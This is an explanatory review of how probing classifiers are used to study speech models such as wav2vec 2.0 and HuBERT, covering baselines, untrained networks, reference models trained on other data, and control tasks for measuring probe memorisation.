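# Baselines, control tasks and zero-shot measures in probing speech models

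## What is a probe, and what can its score mean?

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal activations contain. A researcher feeds examples to a trained network, records the activations at some point inside it, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe or diagnostic classifier, to predict a label from them. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the activations must carry some information about the label. The method took shape in the mid-2010s in work on text and images. Speech researchers now use it to look for information about phones (speech sounds as pronounced), words, tones and speakers in networks trained only on sound recordings.

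Interpreting a probe's score is harder than running the probe. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) considers a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and compared with what.

### From a waveform to labelled vectors

A self-supervised speech model learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden or future parts of the signal. Much of the probing work concerns two such models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained wav2vec 2.0 by hiding about half of the time steps in each recording and having the network pick the right content for each gap from a set that included 100 wrong answers. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sorted short stretches of sound into clusters automatically, then trained HuBERT to predict the cluster of each hidden stretch. Neither network receives phone labels or transcripts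 at this stage, so we can't assume that it represents anything like phones.

The two networks share most of their architecture. A convolutional encoder takes in the waveform as 16,000 numbers per second and passes it through seven layers of small filters that slide along the signal. Each layer moves its filters forward in jumps, and the jump sizes multiply across the layers to give 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. The encoder outputs one vector for each 20 ms time step, called a frame, and computes each vector from 25 ms of sound.

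The frame vectors then pass through a stack of Transformer layers, 12 in the smaller "Base" version of each model. Each layer produces a new vector for every frame. The literature calls this vector, which is 768 numbers long in Base, the layer's representation of the frame. One second of speech yields 49 frames, so the Base layers produce 12 × 49 = 588 vectors. Each layer computes a frame's new vector from all the frames in the recording, so a vector at layer 8 corresponds to a particular 20 ms but can contain information about sounds well before and after it.

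Probing also needs a label for each vector, but most recordings come with a transcript at best. Forced-alignment software can produce labels from the transcript. It looks up the words in a pronunciation dictionary to get a sequence of phones, then uses an acoustic model to find the start and end times at which that sequence best fits the recording. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025), a doctoral thesis that analyses fifteen models, takes phone and word boundaries from one such program, the Montreal Forced Aligner. The resulting labels are estimates and contain some errors.

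Phone boundaries don't always line up with frame boundaries, so some frames contain parts of two phones. One remedy is to label each frame with the phone that covers most of it. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, did this for Gemma-4-12B, a Google language model that takes in raw audio in coarser frames of 40 ms. They didn't need an aligner because their corpus, TIMIT, comes with phone boundaries. Even so, only 68.5% of the speech frames were clean, meaning that at least 80% of the frame fell inside a single phone. Dropping the other, blurred frames barely changed the probe's score, but this is a weak test of how much information they carry, because clean frames make up most of both sets.

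The unit of interest is often longer than a frame, so researchers average the frames it spans. For phones, Pasad averages only the frames in the middle third, because neighbouring sounds affect the edges. A 120 ms vowel covers six frames, so only the middle two are averaged. For words, Pasad averages every frame. For speakers, Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, averaged over the entire utterance. Averaging is convenient, but it discards the order of the frames.

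### The linear probe

The standard probe is about as simple as a classifier gets. Call the frozen vector h. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row of weights per label and b holds one extra number per label. Multiplying a row of W by h and adding the matching entry of b gives a score for that label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. The probe's prediction is the label with the highest probability. Geometrically, the probe can only cut the space of vectors with flat boundaries.

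Training starts with arbitrary values of W and b and adjusts them step by step to make the correct labels more probable, by lowering the sum of −log p(correct label) over the training examples. The speech model is "frozen", meaning that its own weights stay fixed throughout. With 39 phones and 768 dimensions, the probe has 39 × 768 + 39 = 29,991 parameters, compared with about 95 million in the Base model being probed.

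The researcher fits the probe on one part of the data, the training split, and reports accuracy on another part that the probe has never seen. If the same voices occur in both parts, a phone probe can score higher by relying on quirks of those voices. Rahul and colleagues therefore kept each speaker in only one part. They had to make an exception for the speaker probe because it cannot name someone absent from its training data. Its 99.7% accuracy at the best layer therefore measures how well it tells known speakers apart.

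### Chance, majority and relative error reduction

Chance is the accuracy of blind guessing, 1/K for K equally likely labels. Phones are far from equally likely, so chance is too weak a baseline. The majority-class baseline is stricter and easy to compute. *Probing Acoustic Representations for Phonetic Properties* (Ma, Ryant and Liberman, 2020) defines it as giving every frame the most frequent label in the training set.

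Take an invented case. The commonest phone covers 12% of the test frames, and a probe labels 70% of them correctly. Relative error reduction expresses the gain as a share of the gain that was possible:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.70 − 0.12) / 0.88 = 0.66

Always guessing the most common phone gets 88% of the frames wrong, and the probe gets 30% wrong, so the probe removes about two-thirds of the errors. Speech engineers compare recognisers the same way. Baevski and colleagues' system had a word error rate of 2.3%, compared with 4.2% for a rival system, which they reported as a relative reduction of 45%.

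The rescaling can change which of two results looks better. In *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026), linear probes distinguished two Mandarin tones with 82% accuracy in the convolutional layers and up to 99% in the higher Transformer layers. The study trained on equal numbers of the two tones, so the baseline is about 50%, and the error reduction for the 82% result is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. This is slightly below the phone probe's error reduction, although 82% is higher than the phone probe's invented accuracy of 70%.

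Some papers report macro-F1 instead of accuracy, and baselines in the two metrics are not interchangeable. For each label, F1 combines the share of predictions of that label that are right with the share of its true cases that the probe finds. Macro-F1 averages this over all labels, so a rare phone counts as much as a common one. A majority baseline, which always guesses the most common phone, scores zero on every other phone. That is why Rahul and colleagues list a majority baseline of only 0.003 for their 57 phones, although its accuracy would be roughly 8%.

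### Where a high score can come from

If a probe beats the majority baseline, imbalanced labels alone don't explain its score. At least five other uninteresting explanations remain, and several can contribute to the same score.

Vowels differ from fricatives such as "s" in ways visible on a spectrogram, a plot of the energy in each frequency band over time, so a classifier can tell them apart without a deep network. The acoustic baseline trains the same probe on such plain features. If it scores 50% in the invented case, it removes (0.50 − 0.12) / 0.88 = 43% of the majority guesser's errors without a speech model, and only the gain from 50% to 70% can be credited to the model.

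The architecture also contributes to a probe's score, even when the network is untrained. A network with random weights still combines its input in hundreds of new ways, and a linear probe can use some of these combinations. Researchers measure this contribution with an untrained baseline, which applies the same probe to the same architecture with random weights.

Researchers usually hope that learning explains a probe's score, meaning that training arranged the vectors so that the property became readable. The gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores is the closest thing to a direct measurement of learning, but it does not show what kind of training was needed. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) examined aspiration, the puff of air that follows the "p" in "pin" but not in "spin", and included a HuBERT trained on audio other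 than speech. The random network scored above chance but below both trained networks, which reached the ceiling in their intermediate layers. Training therefore helped, but for this property it apparently did not have to be training on speech.

A probe has parameters and is trained on labels, so part of its score may come from its own learning rather than from the model it probes. Training the probe on labels it can only memorize helps check for this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) does so with control tasks, which assign each word a random but fixed label. Rahul and colleagues used a simpler check, shuffling the labels. Their phone probe then scored about 0.015 at either end of the network, against a peak of 0.646 with the real labels.

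Finally, the probe may be detecting a confound, another property that tends to occur with the one under study. For example, nearly every word beginning is also a change from one phone to the next, so a detector of phone changes would do well at finding word beginnings. A test can isolate a confound by including cases where one property occurs without the other. Rahul and colleagues had a probe distinguish word beginnings from phone changes inside words, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 against a majority baseline of 0.43. This rules out the phone-change explanation, but as they point out, the probe could still be using stress, short silences and the sounds that typically begin English words.

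### Four meanings of "encoded"

Even with all five explanations sorted out, a sentence such as "layer 8 encodes phones" remains ambiguous, because "encodes" can stand for at least four claims. Belinkov complains that papers use the terms quality, readability and usability, often without defining them.

The weakest claim is that the property *can be decoded*, meaning that some classifier predicts it from the vectors better than the baselines do. Taken strictly, this is a low standard. The model computes its vectors from the waveform, so any information about the phones that a probe finds in a deep layer was already in the recording in some form.

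Layers differ mostly in how easy the property is to decode with a simple probe or from few examples. In Gemma, the first vectors are only a linear projection of 640 audio samples into 3,840 dimensions, which need not lose any information, yet the linear phone probe reaches a macro-F1 of just 0.04 there. Eleven layers later, it reaches 0.646. Part of the gain comes from earlier frames, which the later vectors also draw on, but much of the phone information was surely in the audio from the start, in a form that a linear probe could not use.

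A property is *prominent in the space* if the ordinary distances between vectors reflect it. A property can be easy to decode without being prominent. Suppose each vector has 768 numbers, one of which differs by 2 between two phones and is otherwise nearly constant, while the other 767 vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. With enough training data, a linear probe can use that one number to tell the phones apart almost without error. But the other 767 numbers contribute an average of about 1,534 to the squared distance between two vectors, with a standard deviation of about 78. The phone difference adds only 4, which is too small to notice against that variation.

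Zero-shot measures test how prominent information is in a model, because they fit no parameters to the labels and use only the model's own distances or probabilities. The ABX test checks whether a sound X is closer to A, a sound from the same category, than to B, a sound from a different category. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the pairwise similarities of a set of items in the model's space with their similarities in another space, such as one of phonetic features.

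The distinction shows up in real models. Pasad compared wav2vec 2.0 with WavLM, a close relative of HuBERT, using a method that fits a linear map to word labels, and the two scored about equally well on word identity. Their scores differed widely on a measure that fits nothing and uses only distances between averaged word vectors. Matching the words frame by frame narrowed this difference, with the largest gain for wav2vec 2.0, so averaging caused part of the gap. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for the benefit of training a model on Dutch. Trained probes detected this benefit well, but zero-shot measures detected it only in part.

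The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the property, and no probe score establishes it. Testing it requires an intervention, such as erasing the property from the vectors and measuring how much worse the model does at its own task. Belinkov reviews experiments of this kind on text models, with mixed results. In one, using a probe to adjust the vectors improved a language model's performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. In another, removing properties that probes had read easily did not necessarily reduce performance by much. A probe can still read the speaker's gender almost perfectly from Gemma's last layer, but whether the model uses it is unknown, and Rahul and colleagues leave that test to future work.

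## How much can be read from the raw sound or an untrained network?

Probes can score surprisingly well on plain sound features and on networks with random weights. How much of a trained network's score can be attributed to training therefore depends on these two baselines, which vary with the label, the architecture and the method of analysis.

### Plain sound features

Speech engineers relied for decades on features that involve no learning. A filterbank measures how much energy a short stretch of sound has in each of a few dozen frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) describe those energies as the overall shape of the spectrum plus progressively finer detail.

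*Probing Acoustic Representations for Phonetic Properties* compared both kinds of feature with four pre-trained networks. The networks are long out of date (one of them, wav2vec, is the predecessor of wav2vec 2.0), but the results are still instructive. The probes labelled single frames from six versions of the TIMIT corpus: the original, one from a second microphone, and four sent over telephone or mobile networks. The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, for MFCCs and for DeCoAR, the best of the four pre-trained networks. "Linear" means logistic regression, and "neural" means a probe with two small hidden layers.

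| Task | Majority | MFCCs, linear | MFCCs, neural | DeCoAR, linear | DeCoAR, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or not | 92.5 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Vowel or not | 60.9 | 84.7 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 91.0 |
| Fricative or not | 28.5 | 60.3 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| Which of 39 phones | 1.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 |

A small neural network trained on MFCCs does as well on vowels as a linear probe trained on DeCoAR's vectors, so pre-training mostly made the information about vowels easier to read. But when the task is to tell 39 phones apart, no probe gets above 46.1 on plain features, and DeCoAR leads by at least 21 points.

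The paper slightly overstates its results when it concludes that pre-trained features won across the board. With the neural probe, Mockingjay, the weakest of the four networks, scores below both MFCCs and filterbanks on vowels and fricatives. A researcher who probed only Mockingjay would have found an F1 of 86 on vowels and might well have attributed that score to pre-training.

The size of the gap also depends on how much sound the baseline covers. One MFCC frame covers 35 ms, which is often shorter than a phone. The study therefore joined each frame to the five before and the five after it, which at steps of 10 ms gives a window of 10 × 10 + 35 = 135 ms. DeCoAR processes the recording in both directions and can use all of it, so some of its lead may come from context outside that window.

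When a probe was trained on one version of TIMIT and tested on another with different recording conditions, its phone score fell by about half with plain features but by only 12–14% with DeCoAR and vq-wav2vec. Part of the benefit of pre-training is therefore robustness to poor telephone lines, which doesn't show up when the probe is trained and tested on the same version.

Even a clear lead over MFCCs could still come from the untrained architecture.

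### Three networks and their random copies

Several earlier studies had reported that phonemes could be decoded from speech networks, but those that Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) reviewed in *Analyzing analytical methods* had not run the same probes on networks with random weights. The paper tested how much this comparison matters.

They picked three networks, none of them self-supervised. The first was a Transformer that transcribes speech, with 12 layers in its encoder. The second was a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order and carries its state from one to the next. It had learned to match photographs with spoken captions. The third transcribes speech like the Transformer but has nearly the same encoder as the caption network. It did not transcribe very well, with a word error rate of 24.4%.

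They ran a classifier and RSA on single frames and then on whole utterances, for both the trained and the random networks. The single-frame classifier is the standard probe. Single-frame RSA takes pairs of frames and correlates the similarity of their vectors with a value of 1 if the phonemes match and 0 if they don't.

The whole-utterance versions first pool all the frames into one vector, either with a plain average or with a weighted average whose weights are fitted to the task. The classifier then predicts which phonemes occur anywhere in the utterance. RSA correlates the similarity of two utterance vectors with the similarity of their phoneme strings, defined as

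1 − (number of edits that turn one string into the other) / (length of the longer string)

"Cat" and "cap" differ in one phoneme out of three, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

For the Transformer, both classifiers and whole-utterance RSA showed a large gap between trained and random weights. For the two recurrent networks, the single-frame classifier showed only a small gap, and in the caption network the random copy scored close to the trained one at every layer. Chrupała and colleagues point out that anyone who had used only the single-frame classifier, the usual method, would have concluded that learning has a weak effect on how recurrent networks encode phonemes. The whole-utterance analyses distinguished the trained versions of these networks from the random ones, starting at the first recurrent layers.

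Single-frame RSA was of little use, with low correlations for both trained and random networks. One possible reason is that two randomly chosen frames seldom share a phoneme, so the match variable is nearly always 0, which limits how high the correlation can be.

In a random recurrent network, the vectors tend to cancel out over an utterance and average to roughly zero. Pooling therefore removes information that the single frames did contain, which accounts for part of the wide gap. For this reason, the whole-utterance result should not be taken as the true size of the learning effect, or the single-frame result as an error. Training did change these networks, but it changed what survives averaging much more than what a linear classifier can get from one frame. The authors recommend always reporting scores for random weights and using whole-utterance analyses alongside the single-frame classifier.

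### Why random recurrent layers help a classifier

The random recurrent networks did more than preserve the phoneme information in their input. The classifier's score was substantially higher in their upper layers, without any training. In simplified form, recurrent layer *i* computes its vector for time *t* as

h(i, t) = f( W · h(i−1, t) + U · h(i, t−1) )

where W and U are matrices of weights, here random, and f is a function that bends its input, for example by squashing large values.

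The W term recombines the features from the layer below. In the caption network, the input has 39 features per frame and each recurrent layer has 2,048 units, so the classifier gets many new combinations. Because f is nonlinear, a flat boundary in the new space can correspond to a curved boundary in the old one, so a linear classifier can make distinctions that it couldn't make on the input.

The U term brings in the layer's own vector from one step earlier. That vector already contains something of the steps before it, so h(i, t) holds traces of the recent past. This is useful for phonemes, many of which unfold over time, such as "t", which is a short silence followed by a burst. Each further layer repeats both operations.

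Engineers have long exploited this effect. In an echo state network, they keep the recurrent weights fixed at random values and train only a simple output model, which takes much less computation than training the whole network. A probe on a random recurrent network has almost the same setup.

A Transformer has no U term. From the first layer on, each frame's new vector combines information from all the other frames. With random weights, nothing makes neighbouring frames count more than distant ones, so the mixture is of little help in identifying the current phoneme, and later layers repeat the same mixing. Chrupała and colleagues found a flat curve across the layers of the random Transformer and suggest this mixing as the likely reason, though they did not test it separately.

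For other labels, the curve can rise with depth. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, probed single frames from six trained models and from copies of two of them, including HuBERT, with random weights. In the random models, accuracy at identifying the speaker rose with depth. They suspect that the later layers in effect average over the whole utterance. That fits the explanation for phonemes, because averaging would help identify a voice that stays the same throughout a recording but not a phoneme that changes every few frames.

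### Untrained copies of self-supervised models

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are mostly Transformer, so their untrained copies should do poorly on phones, and they do. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024), linear probes had to tell "l" from "r", where tossing a coin gives 50%. They reached 90–99% on trained models and 62–71% on untrained ones. The untrained copies were clearly above chance, but nobody would confuse the two ranges.

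Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison beyond English in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*. They plotted results for an untrained wav2vec 2.0 beside those for four versions trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. The results came from linear probes for phones, speakers and lexical tones (pitch patterns that distinguish words), applied to recordings of those four languages and Thai.

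In the trained models, probing accuracy for phones and tones rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle and falls at the end, regardless of the language of the model or the recordings. A model trained on the same language as the recordings starts to outperform the others only around layers 4–6, where its accuracy keeps rising while theirs levels off or drops. Its lead is usually small. In earlier layers, whatever training adds does not seem to depend on the training language.

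Accuracy at identifying speakers follows a different pattern. It is highest around layers 2–4, dips in layers 5–9, and never improves when the languages match. In layers 11 and 12 of the French model, it drops below the untrained network. Mohamed and colleagues had already seen this in the later layers of an English wav2vec 2.0 and of data2vec, a related model. A trained model can score below an untrained one because training arranges the vectors to suit the model's prediction task, which can make a property harder to read than it was under random weights. Gubian and colleagues could not explain the drop in the French model. They noticed that the vectors at layer 11 were unusually uniform in length, but it is unclear whether this is related.

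The untrained baseline matters most when some labels are much more common than others. Dugonjić, Pupier and colleagues (2024), in *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?*, probed a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 7,000 hours of French. One probe predicted each word's part of speech, out of 20. The other predicted how many words to the left or right its grammatical head, the word it depends on, was. The best layers gave 65.5% for parts of speech and 52% for heads, so the two results look fairly similar.

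A copy with re-initialised weights scored about 24% on parts of speech and 35% on heads, and its scores hardly varied between layers. Training removed (65.5 − 24) / 76 = 55% of the random copy's errors on parts of speech, but only (52 − 35) / 65 = 26% on heads. The network probably contributes little to the 35%, because a word's head is very often right next to it and a probe can learn to guess an adjacent word without using the vectors. In the final layers of the trained model, accuracy on heads falls back to this baseline.

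Checkpoints saved early in training show a similar pattern for other labels. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from scratch and probed them starting at step 100, when the models had barely begun to learn. Phoneme identity started at an F1 of about 0.18 and ended at 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. A probe for whether the pitch was high or low for that speaker already scored about 0.74 at step 100, against 0.85–0.86 at the end of training. Scores for phone boundaries rose from 0.65–0.68 to 0.76–0.79.

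Part of this contrast comes from the tasks themselves, because two-way choices have a higher chance accuracy than a choice among 38 phonemes. The boundary score also counts a guess as correct if it falls within one frame of the real boundary. Phones in read English last about 80 ms, or four frames, so a detector that marked every fourth frame regardless of the audio would hit many real boundaries. Even so, a boundary score of 0.79 would be poor evidence that a model had learned to segment speech, while a phoneme score of 0.83 is good evidence that it had learned something about phonemes.

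### Reference models that have learned something else

To find out whether the training had to be on speech, or on a particular language, researchers need a reference model trained only on other data.

| Reference | What a lead over it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sound features | The label is just as easy to read from the spectrum | Whether the lead comes from training or from the architecture |
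| Random weights | The architecture alone produces the score | Whether the training had to be on speech |
| Training on non-speech sound | Practice with any kind of sound is enough | Whether any language would do |
| Training on another language | Practice with any speech is enough | Differences in the amount and kind of recordings |
| Same training history with one language replaced | The training schedule produces the score | How far the replacement resembles the original |

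Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) made most of these comparisons in one study, *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*. They trained separate copies of wav2vec 2.0 on 600 hours each of English, French, Mandarin and non-speech sound, with the same settings, and kept one copy untrained. They then used each network's activations in a linear model to predict the brain activity of 412 people listening to audiobooks. The linear model is also a probe, with brain scans in place of labels, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

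Averaged over the brain, training on non-speech sound raised the correlation by 0.006 over random weights. Training on foreign speech instead added 0.002, and training on the listener's own language added another 0.002. If the study had compared only the native-language model with the random one, readers might have attributed the whole 0.010 gain to learning a language, although 60% of it came from learning about sound in general. In two regions of the temporal lobe that respond to speech, the random network reached 67% of the native model's score and the non-speech network reached 87%. Millet and colleagues write that this high baseline at first surprised them.

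The choice of baseline also affects when a model seems to have learned something. de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, followed nine kinds of structure while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT trained on Dutch. Their baseline was a wav2vec 2.0 trained on non-speech sound. (A 2025 study of Dutch models used both a non-speech and an English model.) Most scores for the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 began to rise at once, but passed those of the non-speech model only after about 10,000 training steps. Scores for parts of speech took about 25,000 steps to do so, and scores for sentence structure about 50,000.

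HuBERT trains in two rounds, and the clusters for its second round come from layer 6 of the first-round model. At that layer, the first-round model did no better than the non-speech model on parts of speech or sentence structure. The non-speech model had never processed any Dutch and could not have learned Dutch grammar, so its score must come from audible cues. Grammatical words such as articles tend to be short and weak, which may be enough to identify some of them.

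A model trained on another language is useful as a reference only to the extent that it otherwise matches the model being probed. Gubian and colleagues used existing models, whose training data ranged from 960 hours for English to 13,000 for Vietnamese. The advantage of a matching language was largest for Vietnamese, and they suspect that the larger and more varied data may be the reason. Millet and colleagues avoided differences in the amount of data by training every model on 600 hours.

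Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, needed an even closer match because they were looking for a very faint effect. Children adopted abroad often lose their first language completely, yet relearn its sounds faster than other people do. To imitate this, the study trained speech recognisers on one language, such as German, then switched them abruptly to another, such as French. Within 4,000 updates, their accuracy on German fell almost to that of a system given scrambled input. The aim was to find out whether the recognisers still retained any German.

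The obvious reference for the "adopted" model is a recogniser trained only on French, but that recogniser was never trained on German and never switched languages. The study therefore added a control that switched from English to French on the same schedule.

Plantinga and colleagues used RSA on German recordings to measure how much the adopted model still resembled a German-only one. On a scale where 0 is the resemblance between a French-only and a German-only model and 100 is that between two models of the same language, its lowest four layers scored 8.3 (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 13.7). The English-then-French control scored 6.3 without any training on German, so RSA alone could not establish a trace of German in particular, even though the adopted model's whole score looks like one when the French-only model is the only reference. Plantinga and colleagues attribute the control's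 score to sounds that the Germanic languages share, but for this pair the control can't distinguish kinship between the languages from the effect of starting on another language.

A linear phoneme probe performed better on the adopted models than on the controls in the lower and middle layers, across six combinations of languages. When the models were trained on German, the adopted one, which had learned it before, reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than the control. The control's earlier training on English therefore saved less than 2% of the steps, so nearly all of the adopted model's advantage came from its earlier training on German. Swapping the lowest layers between the adopted and French-only models reduced this advantage more than swapping any others.

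## How can a probe's capacity create apparent information?

Comparing a trained network with its random copy does not show how much the probe itself contributed to each score, because both networks get the same probe. A probe with a large capacity, meaning one that can fit many different labellings of the data, can learn labels example by example, even if the representation does not group the examples by label.

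### Counting the labellings a linear probe can fit

Probing datasets can be small compared with the probe. For their phone analysis of Dutch models, de Heer Kloots and colleagues took 50 samples of each of 37 phones and trained on 80% of them, which gives 1,480 training examples. They used linear discriminant analysis, but the standard linear probe on the same data, with 768 inputs and 37 labels, would have 768 × 37 + 37 = 28,453 parameters, or 19 per example. One hidden layer of 256 units would raise this to

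(768 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 37 + 37) = 206,373

or 139 per example.

Parameter counts only hint at what a probe can fit. For a linear classifier with two labels, there is an exact answer, which Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions and assume that they are in general position, meaning that no flat surface passes through more than d of them. There are 2^N ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

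2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

Four points in a plane have 16 possible two-class labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 that a straight line can separate. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate every labelling of up to 769 points and exactly half the labellings of 1,538 points. The separable share falls sharply around that number, from about 93% at 1,480 points to less than 0.01% at 1,700. A linear probe could therefore usually fit all 1,480 phone training samples even if each were labelled by a coin toss. The calculation for 37 labels is more complicated, but any two phones have only 80 training examples between them, far fewer than the 769 that a flat boundary can always separate.

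Cover's theorem only establishes that a boundary exists. A penalty on large weights, or too few training steps, can keep the probe from finding it.

### Random labels and held-out data

A probe that fits random labels perfectly in training still can't predict the labels of new examples better than chance, because those labels are random too. The phone probe that Rahul and colleagues trained on Gemma had 3,840 × 57 + 57 = 218,937 parameters and at most 64,000 training frames, so it had ample capacity to fit noise. Yet with shuffled labels it scored about 0.015, no better than guessing phones at random in proportion to their frequencies, which gives about 1/57 = 0.018.

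Fitting noise can even make predictions worse. Rahul and colleagues also predicted pitch and scored the predictions with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is what a probe gets by always guessing the average. With shuffled labels, R² was about −0.06, almost the same as the value from statistical theory. If ordinary least squares fits p inputs to n examples of pure noise, its expected R² on new data is roughly −p/(n − p), which here is −3,840 / (64,000 − 3,840) = −0.064.

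A shuffled-label control is still worth running because it can reveal a fault in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training data, and it gives an empirical chance level for the study's metric. In Gemma, the majority baseline for voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate) had a macro-F1 of 0.35, but the shuffled control had 0.50. The control probe had learned nothing about voicing either, but it predicted both labels, which raises macro-F1.

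The shuffled-label control is a poor test of capacity, though. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 text models to sort the evidence in a prompt into three classes. The probes scored 0.69–0.91 with real labels and 0.33 on average with shuffled ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the classifier was not simply separating arbitrary classes. But a probe of any size would score about 0.33 here, because it cannot predict random labels drawn separately for each new example. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffled only the training labels and kept the real ones for testing. This checks whether the probe's success depends on the link between labels and vectors, but it does not measure memorisation either.

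### When memorised labels carry over to the test

Memorisation raises the held-out score when the same words, speakers or recordings occur in both the training and test data and keep the same labels. If "table" is a noun in the training data, a probe that recognises the word can label it a noun in the test data, even if the representations of different nouns have nothing in common.

The part-of-speech data of de Heer Kloots and colleagues show how large this effect could be. They used three samples of each of 200 word forms, 50 for each of four parts of speech, and never put the same form in both training and test data. If they had instead split the 600 samples at random, with 80% for training, the chance that a test sample's word also appeared in the training data would have been about 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. A probe that recognised words perfectly, stored the part of speech of each word in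 the training data and guessed the rest could then have scored about 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 97% without any information about grammar.

Probes can identify both words and speakers from the representations of speech models. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict word identity from HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The probes stayed well above simple guessing baselines even after the study removed much of the information about phones. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) identified the speaker from single frames of wav2vec 2.0 with 94.5% accuracy, averaged so that each speaker counts equally. If speakers from the training data also appear in the test data, a probe could therefore predict any label that stays the same for a speaker, such as dialect, by memorising which label belongs to each speaker.

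### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They probed ELMo, a 2018 text model with two recurrent layers, on English newspaper sentences. One task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

The control task assigns a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary and uses that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Table" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it appears, and "ran" as a number. The tags are drawn in proportion to their real frequencies, so common tags stay common. Nothing about a word's grammar or context helps to predict its control tag, so the probe has to recognise the word from its vector and memorise its tag. The probe's best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus whatever it gets by chance on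 the rest.

Their second task was to find each word's grammatical head. The control assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. It used rules because the answer is a position in the sentence, and a fixed random position would not make sense for sentences of different lengths.

The measure they derived from these tasks is

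selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, using the probes' default settings, including 1,000 units per hidden layer. The simplest probe for heads is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors together with a weight matrix between them.

| Probe | Part of speech | Its control | Selectivity | Heads | Their control | Selectivity |
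|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives selectivities of 16.7 and 1.3 for the bilinear probe and the one with two hidden layers on heads, but its table lists those values under a different setting.)

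Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. When predicting heads, the probe with one hidden layer learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the grammar. The table's results for tags and heads are not on the same scale, because remembering one of three rules per word is easier than remembering one of 45 tags.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached much of its score by memorising words, but not that it did. The probe with one hidden layer might still have used grammatical information in ELMo's vectors to label the real tags, since it need not memorise words when an easier solution is available. Hewitt and Liang compared the probes' errors. The larger probe was better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases, but it often labelled singular names that end in "s", as in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural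 names. They suggest that it combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" into a category that the vectors did not contain. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small manual inspection, and they present it as a hypothesis.

### Which restrictions reduce memorisation

Hewitt and Liang then looked for settings that lower the control score without lowering the real one. For part of speech, a very small hidden layer worked best. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the accuracy of the probe with one hidden layer was still 97.2% on the real tags, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Forcing the linear probe to pass its information through 10 dimensions lowered its control accuracy to 64.0% and its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.2 points.

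Training on fewer sentences also helped with part of speech, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize arbitrary tags. For predicting heads, it reduced accuracy too much, and a penalty on large weights worked better. The penalty raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2.

Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular restriction at the time. It made the linear and bilinear probes more selective but did little for probes with hidden layers, whose selectivity on part of speech fell slightly. Stopping training early had almost no effect on selectivity for part of speech.

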